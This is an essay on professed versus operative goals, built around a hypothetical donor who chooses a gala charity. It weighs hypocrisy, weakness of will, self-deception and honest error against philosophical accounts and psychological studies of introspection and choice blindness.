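# Professed Goals and Actual Goals: When Apparent Irrationality Is Delusion and When It Is Hypocrisy

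## The gap between stated aims and conduct

People often act in ways that serve their stated aims badly. An onlooker may call such a person a hypocrite, a fool, weak or self-deceived. Each accusation implies something different about what the person wants and believes, and whether the person is irrational depends on which accusation is correct. Two terms help distinguish them. A professed goal is an aim a person says they have, sincerely or not. An operative goal is the aim that best explains and predicts what they choose, whether or not they would admit to it.

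A hypothetical donor has $1,000 to give and says she wants to save as many lives as possible. Charity A would save 0.2 lives with the money (five such gifts would save one person), but giving to it would bring her little notice. She gives to Charity B, which holds a gala. Her gift there saves 0.01 lives and raises her standing among her friends.

### Five explanations

At least five explanations fit these facts. They differ on what she believes, what her goals are, and what she would do if someone showed her the figures.

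She may be knowingly pretending. She believes, correctly, that Charity A saves far more lives, but she wants the standing, and talk of saving lives helps her get it. She would learn nothing new from the figures and would keep giving to the gala, unless perhaps her friends saw them too. This makes her a knowing hypocrite. *Hypocrisy*, a 2020 wiki entry by Ruby and Multicore on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the formal sense of the word as claiming a motive that one does not have.

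She may instead believe what she says. Asked in private, she says sincerely that she is trying to save lives, even though concern for her social standing guides her choice. She is then a deluded agent, meaning someone with a sincere but false belief about her own aims (the term is not clinical here). If she keeps the belief despite the evidence because she has a motive to hold it, this is self-deception. Shown the figures, she would probably doubt them or find a new justification, such as that galas build community, and attend again next year.

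Weakness of will, or akrasia, requires no false belief. The donor knows the figures, cares about the lives and judges that Charity A is the better place for her money, but when the invitation arrives she freely and deliberately gives to the gala instead. Repeating the figures would not help, since she already accepts them. She might well welcome a standing order that made her next donation to Charity A automatically.

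A more ordinary possibility is that she is honestly mistaken about means. She wants to save lives and thinks the gala charity is good at it, perhaps because it is the only one she knows, or because she never considered that one charity could be twenty times as effective as another. If someone told her, she would probably switch.

Sometimes the observer has missed something. Perhaps the friends she meets at the gala give to Charity A on her advice, in which case $950 from them would make up the whole difference. Her goal is then what she says it is, and her beliefs are more accurate than the observer's. An observer who tried to correct her would learn about the donations they had overlooked.

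If she hears the figures and carries on as before, that is evidence against an honest mistake, but it doesn't rule out any of the other four explanations.

### Good ideas that nobody uses

The blogger Katja Grace places cases like this between two poles: hidden motives and innocent failures of knowledge or imagination. A hidden motive is a goal that guides a person's conduct but that they do not avow, whether or not they know of it, so the term covers both the pretending donor and the self-deceived one. Grace's example is people who call human life valuable beyond measure. She observes that most of them know small sums can save lives overseas, and concludes that they do not really want what they say they want. Her example of innocent failure is the Stone Age. People gave up stone tools because they thought of something better, not because stone had stopped being a good way to advertise a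 hard-working character.

The first example is less decisive than Grace makes it seem. If someone knows that a little money would save a life, ignorance can't explain their conduct, but weakness of will still could.

Grace is interested in the puzzling cases between clear delusion and clear hypocrisy. She argues that if an onlooker can think of an improvement on what people do now, many others have probably thought of it too. If the idea is bad, there should at least be signs that somebody looked into it, unless its flaw is obvious. Yet people have often known of an apparently good idea for ages without investigating it or acting on it. Grace takes this as a considerable case for hidden motives, contrary to the common habit of presuming innocence, though she expects most cases to be a confusing mixture of delusion and hypocrisy. She also calls it very plausible that people are behaving sensibly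 and the onlooker is missing something, but she sets that possibility aside.

The argument works only if other people noticed the idea and those of them who wanted the result were likely to act on it, and neither condition is safe to assume.

Experienced people may overlook a way to get what they want, even one that seems obvious to an outsider. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow their crop by tying pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in the sea. Nearly all the farmers had a view on how far apart the pods should be, but about 85% did not know how big their own pods were and would not guess at the best size. Trials on the farmers' own plots showed that their spacing was close to the best and their pod size was far from it. Taking part in the trials changed the farmers' practice very little. They changed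 it once the researchers gave them a summary of the yields from their own plots, broken down by pod size. The paper explains this by limited attention. A farmer who doubts that pod size matters does not watch it, and so never sees the evidence that it does. These farmers had money at stake and, as far as anyone can tell, wanted a good harvest.

Even when people do know, they may not act, and the clearest evidence comes from American pensions. Many US employers add to what a worker pays into a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, until the worker's own payments reach some threshold. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005) studied employees at seven companies who were over 59½ and could therefore withdraw money without penalty. Such a worker could pay in up to the threshold, collect the employer's contribution and withdraw her own money soon afterwards. If she earned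 $52,000 and her employer matched 6% of pay dollar for dollar, she could gain $3,120 a year by making a few telephone calls. Depending on the company, between 20% and 60% of these employees paid in less than the threshold. The version published in 2011 reports that 36% did so at the average firm, giving up an average of $507 a year.

It is hard to name a goal, avowed or hidden, that turning down this money would serve. A survey that explained the free money raised contributions by only 0.67% of income among those who completed it, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The employees who missed out knew less about their plan than the others and were more inclined to put off other profitable steps, which suggests both ignorance and procrastination. If the donor hears the figures and does nothing, the honest mistake becomes less likely, but the employees' behavior shows that people also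 fail to act on information that would benefit them financially.

Habit can also create a gap between aims and conduct, on a smaller scale. When a strike on the London Underground forced commuters off their usual routes, many tried others, and a significant fraction kept to their new route afterwards. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, conclude that these people had not been using their best route, and that the effort of searching for a better one is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The effect was larger where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information played a part. Hypocrisy does not explain the slower commutes, since they would not impress anyone.

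Organisations show inertia too. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities had tested small changes to their letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. The cities had helped to design the changes, had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand and had received the results, but they went on to use the tested version in only 27% of cases. Whether it had worked made little difference, as they adopted 30% of the versions with a clear positive effect and 25% of those that had appeared to do harm. It mattered much more whether the city had already been sending a letter of that sort. If it had, adoption was 67% (14 trials of 21). If the trial had introduced a new letter, adoption was 12% (6 of 52), and the cities that did not adopt the new letter stopped writing.

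The routine for sending an existing letter explains the pattern better than hypocrisy does. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap between old and new letters within a single city, and leaders who were only pretending to want results would have had no reason to want them more where a letter already existed. A defender of Grace could answer that "inertia" is a polite word for not caring much. This objection has some support, since city employees, asked what would most help them to adopt a successful change, put priority from their leaders near the top.

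The remaining difficulty is coordination. An idea can go unused because the people able to adopt it would gain nothing, or because nobody gains by acting first and alone. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) documents the second problem among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true number, then offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up with a job-matching service. Among the men who were not told, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. Three to five months later, the wives of the men who had been told were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

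Grace could fairly say that this case supports her view, because fear of what the neighbours will think is itself a motive, similar to the donor's wish for standing. Yet the men's professed view was sincere, and their inaction showed only that they had a second goal as well. Some of them acted on the view as soon as doing so seemed less risky, which men who privately opposed the idea would have had little reason to do, although most still took the gift card.

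Grace's argument therefore holds within limits. Long neglect of a good idea points to hidden motives when people clearly know the idea, can act on it easily and alone, and have no routine to break. The donor comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. She is giving the money away anyway and needs nobody's cooperation to send it to Charity A. If she has known about Charity A for years, an honest mistake is hard to believe, though her habit of going to the gala every spring might still partly explain her behavior, and so might weakness of will.

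### Why the charge of irrationality has to wait

A belief is what a person takes to be true, and a goal is what a person is trying to bring about. People can go wrong with either, so "irrational" has two ordinary meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009) defines epistemic rationality as making one's beliefs more accurate, and instrumental rationality as achieving what one values. In the essay's example of an inaccurate belief, someone who thinks a room contains a bookcase that isn't there will be disappointed when they go to fetch a book. Slightly more strictly, a person is epistemically rational when their beliefs follow the evidence, and instrumentally rational when they choose what best serves their goals given those beliefs.

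A person's practical reasoning can be sound even when her beliefs are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic. She intends to mix tonic with what she thinks is gin and drink it, but the bottle holds petrol. In one sense she has no reason to drink it. In another sense nothing is wrong with her practical reasoning, because her intention, desire and belief fit together. Her mistake is about what the bottle contains, and whether it is also an epistemic failing depends on her evidence. It would be one if the bottle were plainly labelled "petrol", but not if a prankster had put a false label on it.

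The donor's gift alone does not show whether she is instrumentally rational, because that depends on her goal and her beliefs. If her goal is standing, the gala is the right choice, and an onlooker may call her dishonest but not bad at getting what she wants. If her goal is to save lives and she believes that the gala charity saves more of them, her choice again fits her goal and her belief, like the woman's drink. The gift counts against her instrumental rationality only if she wants to save as many lives as possible and believes that Charity A would save more. Economists meet this problem whenever they try to prove that households invest badly. Choi and colleagues remark that some combination of preferences and information that the researcher cannot see will justify nearly any choice. They took such care over the pension rules because they wanted to find a choice that no such combination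 would easily excuse.

Being "set on" a goal has to mean more than liking the idea of it. Way (2012), in *Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. One desire will go unmet, which is not irrational. It would be irrational to intend to finish the paper and then not work on it. The donor may likewise want both to save lives and to have her friends' good opinion, and a gift that serves only the second desire does not make her irrational. The charge of irrationality holds only if she has actually adopted the aim in the strong form she professes.

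People use "deluded" for two different errors. They call a donor deluded if she wrongly thinks that the gala saves many lives, which is an error about means, and also if she wrongly thinks that saving lives is her aim, which is an error about herself. A table of charities and their results would correct the first error but might not correct the second. A "deluded agent" is someone who is wrong about her own aims, whereas a donor who is wrong only about the charities has made an honest mistake about means. The two errors can also occur together. A donor who is wrong about her aims may keep overestimating what the gala achieves because she would otherwise have to ask why she goes, and in that case her mistake about the charities is no longer an honest one.

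## What makes someone a hypocrite

Many people would call the donor a hypocrite without first asking whether she is pretending, deceiving herself or giving in to temptation. The word "hypocrite" comes from a Greek verb meaning "to answer". *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness* (Crisp and Cowton, 1994) notes that the verb later meant playing a part on the stage. Actors know that they are acting, so the word's history suggests that people ought to ask whether the donor is pretending. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hypocrisy describes two traditions. In the older one, hypocrites advocate principles that they are not committed to, in order to mislead or manipulate others. In the other, they apply standards to other people that they do not apply to themselves. It is easy to be a hypocrite in the second sense without noticing, but hard in the first, because that requires setting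 out to mislead people.

### Saying one thing and doing another

People usually define a hypocrite as someone who says one thing and does another. Christopher Bartel (2019), in *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, argues that this definition fits some people who are not hypocrites and leaves out some who are. Suppose a woman says that drinking alcohol is wrong but has a glass of wine with dinner because she never learned that wine is alcoholic. She fits the definition, but she is only ignorant. Now suppose a man professes a duty to give money to every homeless person he meets, but he feels no such duty and would refuse if asked. He is plainly a hypocrite, but the definition leaves him out if he lives in a rich town where nobody ever asks him for money, because his conduct then never conflicts with his words.

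Bartel therefore adds dispositions to the definition, so that a hypocrite professes a moral belief and either acts against it or is disposed to. The definition now covers the man in the rich town, but it still wrongly counts the wine drinker as a hypocrite, so Bartel also has to ask why a person's conduct doesn't match their words.

On Bartel's account, a woman who says she is a vegetarian on moral grounds may be reporting a disposition (she avoids meat), a value judgement (a vegetarian diet is worthwhile) or a demand on others (they should avoid meat too). He thinks a charge of hypocrisy requires only that she claim the disposition. If she regards her diet as a personal choice, demands nothing of anyone, and then eats a cheeseburger while still professing vegetarianism, she is open to the charge. She would also be open to it if she secretly thought the diet worthless and only claimed to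 follow it, because in both cases she has presented herself as someone who avoids meat.

Two kinds of hypocrite differ in whether they value what they profess. Valmont, in Laclos's novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, arranges for the virtuous Madame de Tourvel to see him doing good deeds, so that she will think he has reformed and he can seduce her. His deeds match what he professes, but he does not value them. Bartel calls him a deceptive hypocrite. The akratic hypocrite does believe what he professes. Bartel's example is a man who sincerely thinks gambling is wrong, perhaps even campaigns against it, but now and then places a bet and feels guilty. He may hide his betting out of shame, but Bartel still counts him as a hypocrite if he admits it publicly as a warning to others. A man who feels the same urge but always resists it is not a hypocrite.

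Bartel concludes that hypocrisy is not a separate wrong. Valmont's conduct is wrong because it is deceptive. The gambler is irrational because he acts against his own belief, and whether he also does wrong depends on whether gambling is wrong. Calling either man a hypocrite adds nothing. Bartel describes the gambler's fault as primarily epistemic, but this label is confusing, because his beliefs about gambling may be sound and his fault is that he fails to act on them.

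### Cases that are neither lying nor weakness

The self-deceived donor does not fit this scheme. She believes what she tells her friends, so she is not lying to them. She also believes that the gala is a good way to save lives, so as far as she can tell, she is not acting against her own judgement. Bartel could say that she is not a hypocrite. He says this about someone who sincerely but wrongly thinks a rule does not apply to them, because he sees nothing hypocritical about a false belief. Or he could count self-deception as deception, but then he could no longer say that deceptive hypocrisy is wrong simply in the way that something like lying is wrong.

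Lynch and Fisher, in *Pure Hypocrisy*, think that even the stretched version would leave out a hypocrite who is morally serious and sincere "all the way down", and whose hypocrisy does not reduce to deceiving others or himself. Such people are committed to the standard they apply to others and believe they meet it, yet they break it, sometimes in the name of morality. Paul Bloomfield (2018), in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, replies that they are probably deceiving themselves. Lynch and Fisher themselves mention how intoxicating it is to combine power with the role of moral crusader, which gives a person a strong motive not to look closely at what they are doing.

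Weakness of will causes Bartel a different problem, because it does not always look like hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, Rossi (2021) imagines two variations on the story of Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who condemned homosexuality while secretly having sex with a man. In the first, Haggard is sincere, gives in once, feels terrible, tells his congregation, resigns and stops condemning others. Rossi does not think this man is a hypocrite, and that seems right. In the second, he keeps giving in. He feels guilty each time but does not dwell on it, because that would spoil his picture of himself as pious, and he goes on blaming other people, especially those who plead weakness. This man seems hypocritical. Both men act against their sincere beliefs, so weakness of will cannot explain the difference between them. They differ because the second man expects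 others to take responsibility for their conduct but does not take responsibility for his own.

Bartel may be right that people can be hypocrites without making demands on others. But when they do make demands, those demands can matter in a way that neither "liar" nor "weak-willed" captures. Margaret Shea's account in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* centers on such cases. She thinks the distinctive vice of hypocrisy is blaming others for something while sparing oneself the pain of blame one believes such conduct deserves. Some people do this by hiding what they did, and others by persuading themselves that their own case is different. Shea gives the example of Dave, who resents his girlfriend's lies but lies to her too. He reasons that it is wrong to deceive a coolheaded person like him, but that she is hypersensitive. Shea tests this sort of reasoning by imagining that the other person also met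 the condition, which here means that Dave's girlfriend was coolheaded too. If Dave would then find a new condition to excuse his lies, coolheadedness was never his reason.

The test would work on the donor. If she says she prefers the gala because it builds community, one can ask whether she would switch to Charity A if it built community too. But she blames nobody, so she lacks the vice Shea describes, whichever explanation of her conduct is true. Shea thinks the vice is also absent in a gay politician who secretly sees nothing wrong with being gay but attacks a gay rival to win votes. He is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense, and Shea thinks he behaves badly, but he is not dodging blame he believes he deserves. So on Shea's account, a person can know he is pretending and still lack the vice.

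### Whether a sincere person can be a hypocrite

The political theorist Judith Shklar, whom Bartel quotes, calls hypocrisy an act "designed to deceive others". By that description, the self-deceived donor is not a hypocrite, because she does not intend to deceive others. The philosophers Béla Szabados and Eldon Soifer also think hypocrisy always involves deception, but they include self-deception, so in their view she can be a hypocrite.

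Rossi doubts that hypocrisy needs even that much deception, citing the biblical King David. David slept with Bathsheba and brought about her husband's death. When the prophet Nathan told him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, David was furious with the rich man, and Nathan replied, "You are the man." Szabados and Soifer read this as self-deception. Rossi answers that David may never have thought about what he had done, since he was powerful and nobody dared to mention it. If so, he had no beliefs about his conduct, false or otherwise.

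Crisp and Cowton argue that earlier writers went wrong by overlooking distinct forms of hypocrisy. They distinguish pretence, blame, inconsistency and complacency, and propose that all four share a lack of moral seriousness. A person can lack moral seriousness regardless of what she knows. Someone who took saving lives seriously would want to find out whether her money saved any, so the self-deceived donor would count as a hypocrite if she deceived herself because she did not care enough to check.

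Bloomfield objects that hypocrisy is not always about seeming good, or about morality at all. One of his seven cases is Ortcutt, a hired killer who rebukes a younger colleague in front of their boss for being squeamish about killing a priest. Ortcutt once felt the same way and is ashamed of it, so he is pretending to be worse than he is. Another is a diner who noisily slurps soup while criticising someone else for chewing with their mouth open.

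To cover all seven, Bloomfield defines hypocrisy as an attempt to take a wrongful advantage by using one standard in private, or in some situations, and a different one in public, or in other situations of the same type. A politician who feigns religious faith for votes is therefore a hypocrite, but the Jews who feigned Christian belief to escape the Spanish Inquisition were not, since they took no unfair advantage of anyone. Bloomfield also counts self-deceived people as hypocrites. He compares them to people who cause harm through negligence, because we expect adults to know themselves well enough to avoid blatant double standards. He even includes Bates, a dull and unreflective man who grieved excessively for years over his mother and now criticises his cousin for not coping better with the death of his own, without ever thinking to compare the two. Bloomfield would excuse Bates only if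 he could not have noticed the double standard. These verdicts are reasonable, but they fit the definition badly, because it is odd to say that someone is attempting to take an advantage he has never thought about. Bloomfield would reply that the satisfaction of criticising others is enough of an advantage.

Rossi defines hypocritical behavior, without using the word "attempt", as an inconsistency that expresses a person's real or supposed values and shows pretentiousness, self-righteousness, complacency or partiality. Of these four, Rossi defines only pretentiousness in terms of knowing misrepresentation. The example closest to the donor is Polly, a geologist who says it would be deeply immoral to work for an oil company. A few weeks after hearing that the starting salary is $500,000, she has a job at BP and explains that the science turned out to be murkier than she had thought. If wanting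 the money made her read the evidence selectively, and she sincerely believes she weighed it fairly, she is self-deceived and, on this account, a hypocrite.

Fritz, another of Rossi's characters, condemns parents who gamble with large sums, then sends $25,000 to a "Prince Faisal" who emailed him promising a share of oil revenues. He doesn't consider this a gamble because he thinks princes can be trusted. His ignorance is his own fault, but it shows only that he is foolish and gullible, so Rossi does not call him a hypocrite. A donor who gives to the wrong charity through an honest mistake seems to be in the same position. But if she never checked because she was too pleased with her own generosity, she looks complacent, and complacency is on Rossi's list. Her beliefs about her aims and the charities could be the same in both cases. An observer would have to judge her character to decide whether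 she was a hypocrite, and would learn little from the answer about whether she was irrational.

### How people use the word

Philosophers in this debate often appeal to what people would ordinarily call hypocrisy. In *Hypocrisy: What Counts?*, Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013) asked 959 introductory psychology students at a large university in the American Midwest to read 12 short stories and say whether the person described in each was hypocritical. Groups averaging about 107 students read different versions of the same story.

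Students were more likely to call someone a hypocrite if he had deceived others, but many did so even without deceit. When a teacher who smoked warned his students against smoking and told them about his own habit, 38.9% of respondents called him hypocritical, compared with 71.4% when he did not mention it and 90.3% when he lied about it. When a parent openly admitted having drunk alcohol and smoked marijuana at 17 and told his son not to, 56.8% called him hypocritical, a high figure for someone who may simply have changed his ways. In an earlier experiment by Barden, Rucker and Petty, described in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* (2022), people were more lenient when the bad conduct came before the statement of principle, because the person then seemed to have reformed.

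The stories about weakness of will and self-deception bear most directly on whether a hypocrite must be insincere.

| Person | Version of the story | Share who said "hypocritical" |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-drug campaigner with a back injury | Takes painkillers for the pain, then never again | 11.9% |
| | Takes them for the pain and becomes addicted | 45.5% |
| | Takes them once, at a party, under pressure from friends | 64.4% |
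| Anti-drug campaigner with no injury | Takes painkillers often because she likes the feeling | 91.8% |
| Priest who preaches against adultery | Resists for months, then sleeps with a married woman once | 83.2% |
| | Resists for months, then begins a long affair | 91.8% |
| Idle student who criticises idle students | Knows that he is a poor student | 90% |
| | Sincerely believes that he works hard | 74.3% |
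| Student attracted to men, active against homosexuality | Knows that he is gay | 72.3% |
| | Has convinced himself that he is not | 85.5% |

Weakness of will was a good excuse for the campaigner who gave in to pain once, but it barely excused the priest, even though he had held out for months. Self-deception hardly excused anyone. It lowered the share of people who called the idle student hypocritical and raised the share in the other case, but in both cases the share was still about three-quarters or more.

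The direction of those two changes is weak evidence. A separate group of students who checked the stories saw no significant difference in self-deception between the two idle students. In the other story, the man who knows he is gay also does little to control his feelings, so the two versions differ in more than self-deception. The overall level is more informative, and suggests that these students did not think a hypocrite has to know what he is doing.

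Another result from the study is awkward for Bartel. Participants read about John, a student who believes that cheating on tests is wrong, routinely cheats, and has never told anyone what he believes. Of those who read this version, 48.1% called him hypocritical. When John also secretly looked down on other cheats, 91.2% did. He cheats and deceives nobody about his principles in both versions, so only his attitude to other people differs. If "hypocrite" meant no more than "liar or weak-willed", that attitude should have made little difference, but it nearly doubled the figure.

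American students are a narrow sample. Effron, Markus and colleagues (2019), in *Hypocrisy and culture*, found that people react more harshly to those who fail to practise what they preach in cultures that stress independence than in cultures that stress interdependence. The majority view among students also doesn't settle what hypocrisy is, and Alicke and colleagues concede that lay judgements are sometimes mistaken. But their study shows that we cannot infer that someone is pretending just because others call them a "hypocrite".

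### The narrow sense

People may call the donor a hypocrite whether she is pretending, weak-willed or self-deceived, so the word is too broad for deciding whether someone is irrational.

The narrower term "knowing hypocrite" covers only someone who professes a goal or value that they know they do not hold. The pretending donor, the man in the rich town and Valmont are all knowing hypocrites. The remorseful gambler is not, because he does hold the value he professes. The self-deceived donor is not one either.

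Calling someone a hypocrite in this sense does not accuse them of wrongdoing. Rossi discusses Franck, a Jew living under Nazi occupation who carries forged papers and sometimes voices Nazi opinions to avoid suspicion. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay calls such a person a hypocrite who has done nothing wrong, while Rossi would rather not call him a hypocrite at all. Franck professes values he knows he does not hold, so he is a knowing hypocrite in the narrow sense, and he is also acting rationally.

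Hypocrites who know they are pretending may be less common than accusations of hypocrisy suggest. Daniel Statman, whom Bloomfield quotes, argues that pretence and self-deception so often lead to each other that cynical, calculating hypocrites "mainly inhabit novels and plays". Bloomfield finds this naive and thinks plenty of people knowingly deceive others, often about trivial things.

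## How people can be sincerely wrong about their own aims

If Statman is right that calculating hypocrites are rare, people must often be mistaken about why they act. When the donor says that she goes to the gala to save lives, she claims that she intends her money to save lives and implies that this intention, not her friends' approval, explains where the money goes. She could be right about the intention and wrong about the explanation.

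### Reasons that people infer

A person can be wrong about her own aims without having any motive to be. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people who explain their own behavior usually do not observe its causes. Instead, they report the causes they judge plausible, much as an onlooker would. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and tend to be wrong otherwise.

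In the best-known study, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. The right-most pair beat the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

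People also cite causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing it made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect that the others reported. Both groups seem to have relied on a shared theory about what moves readers, and reading the description did not help students judge its effect.

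These studies show less about aims than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that a person knows her own evaluations and plans better than an observer does. A shopper who says she was looking for the best stockings is right about what she was trying to do, and wrong only about what made one pair look best. In a related objection, *Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, when only the process is a proper target for introspection. The donor resembles the shopper if the thought of an evening among friends makes the gala charity look better to her, without her seeking their approval. For standing to be her operative goal, she would have to switch her giving to another charity if approval came from supporting that one instead.

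People do much better at reporting how they weighed the things in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, that differed on nine features. They then reported how much each feature had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average participant's correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films (1 is perfect agreement). Decision scientists who knew the design had predicted 0.44 for homes. Outsiders who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, identified the weights less well than the participant did, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from their own behavior.

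The task made accuracy easier because a table listed every feature and people had little to hide. Morris and colleagues note that in social choices, people may want to stay ignorant of their biases or may not want to reveal them. A table of the donor's options would need a row for her friends' approval, and she might not admit, even to herself, that their approval affected her choice.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

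People sometimes explain their choices with reasons that cannot be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when their later remarks were counted. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had really made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of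 the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

But someone who says nothing may still have noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled out participants simply being afraid to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers at the University of Tübingen tested this more directly by having 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which then displayed the wrong picture on eight trials. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at the wrong pictures, a sign of surprise, even when they did not object.

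Ten of the 41 never objected. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for choosing them. An observer would have concluded that these eight were sincerely mistaken about their own choices, but they were pretending, apparently just to get on with the task.

Some of the blindness is probably still real. When the Tübingen researchers used black-and-white faces, as in the original experiment, 23 new participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. Even that figure may be too high, since people who learn of a trick can work out afterwards where it must have happened. Deference to the experimenter explains another part of the effect. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that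 people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

People are also harder to fool about things they know or care about. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites one experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. So although choice blindness shows that a person can sincerely invent a reason within seconds, it is weaker evidence about the donor, who has had years to think about her giving.

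### Two paradoxes of self-deception

The donor, unlike someone judging stockings, has something to lose by learning the truth. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Latané and Darley asked participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and participants always said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may strongly want to deny that something so trivial decided whether they helped.

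According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on one person deceiving another. The deceiver knows the truth and intentionally misleads the victim into believing something false. Two paradoxes arise when the same person plays both parts.

The static paradox concerns her state of mind. As the deceiver, she believes she goes to the gala for the standing, but as the victim, she believes she does not. It seems impossible for anyone to believe a claim and its denial at the same time in full awareness.

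The dynamic paradox concerns how a person comes to deceive herself. She has to know about a plan to fool herself to carry it out, but that knowledge would keep it from working. If she decides to stop reading reports on charities so that she can go on thinking well of herself, she already knows what she would probably learn from them and why she is avoiding them.

### Davidson's donor and Mele's donor

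Philosophers who think self-deception is intentional try to separate the deceiver from the victim, and one way to do this is in time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and sincerely believes that she is innocent. She never holds both beliefs at once, because she has forgotten the truth by the time she believes the lie. But few people fool themselves so elaborately, and forgetting doesn't explain the donor's case, since she goes back to the gala every year.

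Donald Davidson divides the mind instead. He thinks a person can believe both a claim and its denial if a boundary in her mind keeps her from putting the two together. Other philosophers imagine a second agent inside the person, with its own beliefs and intentions, but Davidson needs only the boundary. On his account, the unwelcome belief also helps produce the welcome one. Because the donor believes she is seeking social standing, and hates the thought, she looks for signs that she is generous. The boundary removes the static paradox, but it does not explain how an intention she is unaware of can guide what she reads and remembers.

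Alfred Mele thinks that in ordinary self-deception, a person need not intend to deceive herself or also believe the truth. On his account, she deceives herself if she holds a false belief despite having evidence against it, because a desire or emotion has biased how she treats that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who badly wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties and so misreads the signs of them. Allison may never have believed that her daughter had them. Philosophers call this account deflationary because it explains self-deception without hidden intentions or a divided mind.

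Critics ask why, if desires bias beliefs in this way, people so often fail to believe what they would like to be true. Mele answers that people want more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would harm them more. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Josh loves a particular chocolate and would hate to give it up over a false report that its makers exploit farmers, so he demands a lot of proof. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly trusting the makers would damage his credibility, so he would take the same report more seriously. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people often stay clear-sighted even when a comforting mistake would do them little harm. Mele replies that theories based on intention have a similar problem.

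The donor is like Josh before he takes the fair-trade job. She loses her good opinion of herself if she wrongly decides that she is a status-seeker, whereas wrongly deciding that she is generous harms the strangers whom a better charity would have saved.

She is deluded in both Mele's and Davidson's versions, because she holds a false belief about her aim. In Davidson's version she also holds the true belief, so she has some knowledge of her aim, while in Mele's she need not know it at any level.

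Her behavior might help decide between them. Porcher (2012), in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, stresses that self-deceived people behave inconsistently, with some of their actions fitting the false belief and others the true one. Suppose the donor talks happily about the lives she saves but changes the subject whenever anyone mentions an independent evaluation. Mele's account can explain this only if she at least suspects the truth. Mele does allow for suspicions, which fall short of belief.

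A later confession would not settle the matter either. People who come out of self-deception often say that they knew all along. Orlandi argues in *'I knew all along'* that they had only suspected the truth, and that hindsight makes them remember the suspicion as a belief.

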